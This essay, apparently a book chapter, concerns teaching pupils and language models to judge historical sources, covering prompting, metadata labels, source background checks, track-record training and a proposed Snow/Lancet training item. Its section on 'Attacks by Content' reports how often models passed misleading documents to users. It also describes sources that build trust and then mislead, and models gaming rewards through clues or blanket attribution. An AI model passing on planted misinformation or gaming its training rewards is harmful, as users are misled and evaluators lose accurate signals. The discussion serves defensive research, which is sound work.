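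That second use also requires a more exact date. History Connected dates the painting to 1912, two decades earlier than the test does. The difference doesn't matter for questions about 1621, since both dates are far too late. But a historian connecting the picture to the anxieties of its own time needs to know whether Ferris painted it before the First World War or during the Depression.

The group's other task has the same gap. Students look at an 1861 Japanese print, "Picture of Flourishing America", and learn that one of its buildings is identical to a castle in Denmark. They get credit for explaining why this makes the print doubtful evidence of American life, but nobody asks them what it suggests about how a Japanese artist put together an image of America.

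### What six months of lessons changed

Reisman (2012), in *Reading Like a Historian*, tested whether ordinary schools could teach these habits. Her study involved 236 pupils aged about 16 or 17 in five San Francisco high schools. For six months, some classes used lessons built around conflicting documents while others had their usual teaching. Pupils in the document-based classes did better on historical thinking, applying it to current issues, factual knowledge and general reading comprehension.

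Thurtell, a teacher who heard Reisman present the work, describes the lessons in *How to Teach Students to Think Like Historians*. Each lesson began with about ten minutes of background, followed by half an hour with documents on a question such as why the Homestead strike of 1892 turned violent. The worksheets named each skill that pupils were practising. Teachers were supposed to read a document aloud and say what they were thinking as they went, though most didn't question the documents enough.

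Pupils improved less at comparing documents with one another and at placing them in their period. Struggling readers beat their counterparts on three of the four measures, but not on applying the skill to current issues. Reisman didn't assign pupils to the lessons at random, so some of the difference may come from the classes themselves. The study is still decent evidence that explicit practice works, because the advantage appeared on such different measures.

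Marino, who gave readers ten faulty sources on Passchendaele, complains that most such research and teaching focuses on whether a source is reliable. He suggests also teaching what each type of source is good for. For example, newspapers can show how the public heard about an event, and memoirs can show how the people involved wanted others to remember it. This is a sensible starting list, but he didn't test whether it helps. A pupil could also apply it too mechanically and overlook that a general's memoir may be the only account of what he said at a meeting.

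His results suggest also teaching readers to check a source against other evidence. Without that check, a reader can't tell which parts of an army dispatch are spin. Some of the experts and doctoral students made this check when they proposed a use for a source, but none of the high-school students did.

### Teaching a model to separate use from mention

One method for models is based on a distinction from philosophy. A person *uses* a claim when she asserts it, and *mentions* it when she repeats it to say something about it. "The vaccine changes your DNA" uses the claim, while "it's wrong to say that the vaccine changes your DNA" only mentions it.

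Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, studied how missing this distinction affects software that detects misinformation and hate speech. People who rebut a false post usually repeat some of its words, so a program that reacts to those words may flag the rebuttal too. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, flagged about 10% of rebuttals as misinformation. Across both tasks, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the rebuttals it mistook for uses, compared with 4.5% of those it recognised as mentions.

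The researchers then wrote a prompt with three parts. It defined the distinction and stated that mentioning a harmful claim doesn't make a text harmful. It included worked examples. It also told the model to think step by step and decide whether the words were used or mentioned before classifying the text. The results for misinformation were:

| Prompt | Rebuttals wrongly flagged | Misinformation correctly flagged |
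|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| Definition and instruction only | 7.3% | 89.6% |
| Examples only | 5.3% | 86.1% |
| All three parts | 4.2% | 89.6% |

A model could reduce its false alarms by flagging less overall. That explains some of the improvement from the examples alone, which lowered correct detection by almost six points. But the full prompt removed more than half of the false alarms and lowered correct detection by only 2.4 points, so the model was probably making the distinction better. For hate speech, false alarms fell from 8.9% to 1.6%.

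The remaining errors are likely to matter for history. The models recognised rebuttals more easily when they contained forceful words such as "lying" and "fake", but scholars rarely write like that. A historian may calmly set out a false theory for two pages before rejecting it, as in the chapter on the rumour about Obama's religion.

GPT-4 is now very old, and the 2026 experiment in which Robin reads a worksheet aloud suggests that most recent models can tell when a speaker isn't vouching for a sentence. Telling models not to fact-check can also help them report a false belief. But even perfect performance on these tasks would leave the main problem unsolved, because use and mention describe what the writer does with a claim, and the reader must still choose whether to treat the source as testimony or as a trace. The *Courier* asserted the accusation against foreign agitators, but a model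 that correctly classified this as use would still have to decide what the article was evidence for.

### Labelling documents during training

In ordinary training, a model often sees text with no clear sign of who published it and has to guess the source from the style. A developer can add a label to the start of each document, such as its web address, its date or a credibility rating. The model then learns what tends to follow each label. For example, it learns that "Foreign agitators caused the strike" is more likely to follow the name of an employers' newspaper from 1919 than the name of a modern history journal.

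An early experiment showed that models can learn which labels mark useful texts. In 2024 Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues marked training texts with random strings. Texts with one kind of string helped the model answer later questions, while texts with another kind didn't. When the researchers then trained the model on new texts, it made more use of those with the helpful kind of string, even though nobody had explained what the strings meant.

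*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a later method, which puts web addresses in front of documents for most of the training and leaves them out at the end so that the model also works without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched an ordinarily trained one with a third less data. This is useful for efficiency, but it doesn't show that the model has learned what each website is good evidence for.

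Credibility ratings could do harm if they teach a model to take less from anything marked "low credibility", because the model may then learn less about what the *Courier* printed. A historian would want the model to remember the accusation as firmly as any other fact, without believing it. To check for this problem, a developer would need to ask the trained model both what caused the strike and what the paper said about it.

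### Giving a model a background check

Labels added in training don't cover websites that appear afterward. In 2024, Michael Schlichtkrull showed that a system can search for evidence about a source's credibility and pass it to the model along with the source's text. Careful readers do something similar when they look up a newspaper before quoting it.

His later work tests what such information does. In Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, a research agent finds a misleading document and has to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. He tried 60 invented scenarios on 19 models, and counted how often each model passed the document on:

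| Model | No help | Fact-check of the claim | Warning about the source | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65.0% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The warning worked better than the fact-check in all 19 models. This is strong evidence that models respond to information about a source when they are shown it, but much weaker evidence that they weigh it well, because these rates count only attacks. A model that rejected every document would get a perfect score, and Llama 3.1 8B may have got its zeros by doing roughly that.

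Leaving the document out is also wrong for someone studying what fraudulent websites tell their visitors. A background check could help her too if it described the source instead of just warning against it. For the *Courier*, it might read: "This is a local newspaper whose owner held shares in the mill. The article on the strike is unsigned."

(Background checks cost extra time and money, as Schlichtkrull acknowledges. He suggests first deciding which claims are important enough to check.)

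### Learning from a track record

Some sources have no reputation to look up, but their past answers are available. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models to learn from such records. A model had to answer a question after seeing how several peer models had answered it and earlier questions.

The researchers first used ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good answers. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, with one peer that was always right and another that was always wrong. It reached 86.5% on a mathematics test when it could see the peers' reasoning. When the researchers swapped the peers' roles on the final question, so that the previously reliable one was wrong, accuracy fell only to 81.1%. The small drop shows that the model had mostly been evaluating the current answers and ignoring the peers' past accuracy.

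So they split the task in two:

1. *Describe the peers.* The model sees only the earlier rounds. It writes a profile of each peer and names the most reliable one.
2. *Answer the question.* The model sees its own profiles, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the earlier rounds.

The model earned a reward for naming the right peer in the first step and another for the right answer in the second. Accuracy on the mathematics test rose to 100%, compared with 94.6% when only the final answer earned a reward. (The scores are all multiples of 1/37, which suggests a test of about 37 questions, so that difference is two questions.)

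Separating the steps seems to have been essential. When the researchers added the reward for naming the reliable peer to the original one-step version, accuracy dropped from 86.5% to 75.7%. The model had learned to guess the right name from clues in the new answers, without using the record.

Newer and larger models benefited from the two steps even without the training. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.8% to 98.9% on a general-knowledge test with three deceptive peers.

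The method also created a weakness. With the two steps, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40% when the reliable peer was wrong. This drop confirms that the model was using the peer's record, but it also means that a source could build a reliable record and then mislead the model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

For historical sources, the reward has the same fault as a single reliability score, because it assumes that one source is best for every question. The two steps are still worth copying, because they make a model consider who is speaking before reading what he said, as Wineburg's historians did. The profile would need to record what the source was in a position to know and what its author wanted, so that the model could use it for either kind of question.

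### A training item from 1855

Each of these methods teaches one part of the skill. None of the researchers trained a model to use the same source as testimony for one question and as a trace for another, then tested it on both. Reisman's lessons and the Thanksgiving task didn't do this for people either. The rule sheets for hearsay questions came closest, but they were prompts rather than training, and the legal category they taught differs somewhat from the historian's.

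The following training item illustrates what such teaching could look like. In March 1855 John Snow, a London doctor who had argued that contaminated water spread cholera, gave evidence to a parliamentary committee considering a bill against trades that produced foul smells, such as boiling bones. Snow appeared on the manufacturers' side and said that the smells didn't cause epidemics. In June the *Lancet*, a leading medical journal, ridiculed him in an editorial, which said that he had no facts to support his opinion and that he was alone in holding it.

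The model receives the editorial, with the journal's name and the date, and answers three questions in separate conversations. Good answers might be:

- *Do vapours from rotting matter cause cholera?* "No. A bacterium causes it, and people usually catch it by swallowing contaminated water or food."
- *What did the* Lancet *think of Snow's evidence?* "It rejected it. In June 1855 the journal told its readers that such vapours were dangerous and that Snow had nothing to support his view."
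- *What did doctors in general believe?* "The editorial suggests that Snow's view was unpopular, since a leading journal was willing to mock it. It can't show how many doctors agreed with the journal. Textbooks, other journals and the debates of medical societies would be better evidence."

The first question needs careful wording. "Does bad air cause disease?" would be a poor choice, because some diseases do spread through the air and some fumes are poisonous. Snow was right about cholera, but he could still have been wrong about other things he told the committee.

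The third question is the hardest because the editorial itself makes a claim about other doctors. When the *Lancet* said that Snow was alone, it was giving testimony about the profession, and it had a reason to make him look isolated. Historians know from other sources that many doctors of the time blamed bad air. A model may say so, as long as it doesn't cite the editorial as proof.

### Scoring the questions as a set

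A trainer could mark each answer separately, but then a model could do fairly well without learning the distinction. It's better to give credit only when all three answers are right. Suppose one model always believes the source and another always dismisses it:

| Strategy | Cause of cholera | The *Lancet*'s view | Doctors' beliefs | Average | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always believes the source | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 33% | 0 |
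| Always dismisses the source | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 33% | 0 |
| Adjusts to the question | Right | Right | Right | 100% | 1 |

The first model's answer is that vapours cause cholera and that every doctor but Snow agreed. The second model classifies the editorial as unreliable and draws no conclusions from it, even about the *Lancet*.

Mixing the two strategies doesn't help much. Suppose a model pays no attention to the question and accepts the source with probability $t$ each time. It gets the first question right when it dismisses the source, and the second when it accepts it. Its average on those two questions is

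$$\frac{(1-t)+t}{2}=\frac{1}{2}$$

whatever $t$ is, but it gets both right with probability only

$$t(1-t)\le\frac{1}{4}$$

Making the model more suspicious lowers $t$, which improves the first answer but makes the second worse. The model has to treat the two questions differently to get above one quarter reliably.

A trainer would have to block several ways around this test. Any good model already knows what causes cholera, so it could answer the first question without judging the editorial. Invented cases such as the mill strike avoid this, because the model can't already know the answer. But if the right answer about the strike is always "this article doesn't establish the cause", a model could learn to say that about everything. The set should therefore include a plain fact that the paper's reporters would have known and had little reason to falsify, such as the day the mill reopened.

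A model might also learn that interested parties are always wrong. Snow's own evidence would make a good companion item, since he spoke on the manufacturers' side and was right about cholera.

The wording of the questions could also give away the answer. If every question about belief begins "What did the *Lancet* think", the model can learn to respond to that phrase, much as Zhou and colleagues' model relied on clues instead of reading the record. Some questions should hide their type. For example, answering "Why might a reader of the *Lancet* have distrusted Snow?" requires using the editorial as a trace, but the question doesn't mention a belief or a claim.

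Scoring only complete sets may make training slow at first. If a model has an independent half chance of getting each answer right, it would get all three right in only one set in eight and receive no reward for the rest. A trainer could reward individual answers early on and switch to complete sets later, but scoring complete sets is clearly better for testing.

### When attribution hides the answer

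A model rewarded for careful attribution may start attributing every claim. Asked what causes cholera, it might reply, "According to Snow, contaminated water spread cholera, while the *Lancet* blamed foul vapours." This is a fair summary of an argument in 1855, but a bad answer for someone asking today, who could easily conclude that doctors still disagree.

An attributed sentence can be true whether or not the claim is, so a model that has learned to avoid false statements has a strong incentive to add "some said" even to a settled fact. The chatbots that described Pravda's false claims as part of "conflicting reports" misled users in a similar way.

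The marking scheme should take credit away when a model attributes to a source something that the evidence has settled, or states one side's guess as fact. Nobody knows the cause of the mill strike, so a good answer can say little more than "the *Courier* blamed foreign agitators, but its article doesn't show that they were responsible." Training needs plenty of both settled and unsettled cases, or the model will swap one mistake for the other.

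Giving each side equal space causes a related problem. If a user asks about the dispute of 1855, a good answer would include both a fair account of the *Lancet*'s reasons and the fact that Snow turned out to be right about cholera. Omitting that fact for the sake of balance would deprive the reader of the most useful information the model could give.

People can also exploit attribution. Gligorić and colleagues warn that writers can use mentioned language to hide what they mean. For example, the *Courier* could have printed "it is said in the town that foreigners are behind the strike" across its front page. A model with too simple a rule would treat this as a neutral report of gossip. But a paper that prints a rumour on its front page and nothing against it is helping to spread the rumour, whoever started it.

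### Does the skill carry over to new sources?

The struggling readers in Reisman's study learned to question historical documents but didn't do better than other pupils on current issues. A model could have the same problem. One trained on thousands of newspaper editorials might learn to allow for their slant but still treat the minutes of a company meeting as a full record of what people said there.

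Distrust, on the other hand, can spread too easily. In some versions of the prompt in Guan's experiment with the invented village of Harrow, the better forecaster said that a river spirit told him the water level. The models then gave less weight to his word even on natural explanations, though his record of correct forecasts was the same. Some caution about such a man is reasonable, but a model trained on many cases in which the *Courier* is wrong about strikes could similarly begin to doubt its weather reports.

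A fair test would use types of source that were left out of the training. A developer might train a model on newspapers and editorials, then test it on diaries, police reports and paintings, including some partisan sources that are right and some honest ones that are wrong. The Thanksgiving painting would work well if the test added a question about what the picture can tell us about Ferris's own time.

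The test should also leave out any reminder to think about the source. Prompts that ask a model to rate a source's reliability first have helped a little, but most users won't write them. Marino's students could explain what was wrong with a source when he asked them to, whereas Wineburg's historians looked for the author's name without being told to. A user who pastes in an old newspaper cutting and asks "what happened here?" needs a model that considers the source unprompted, as the historians did.
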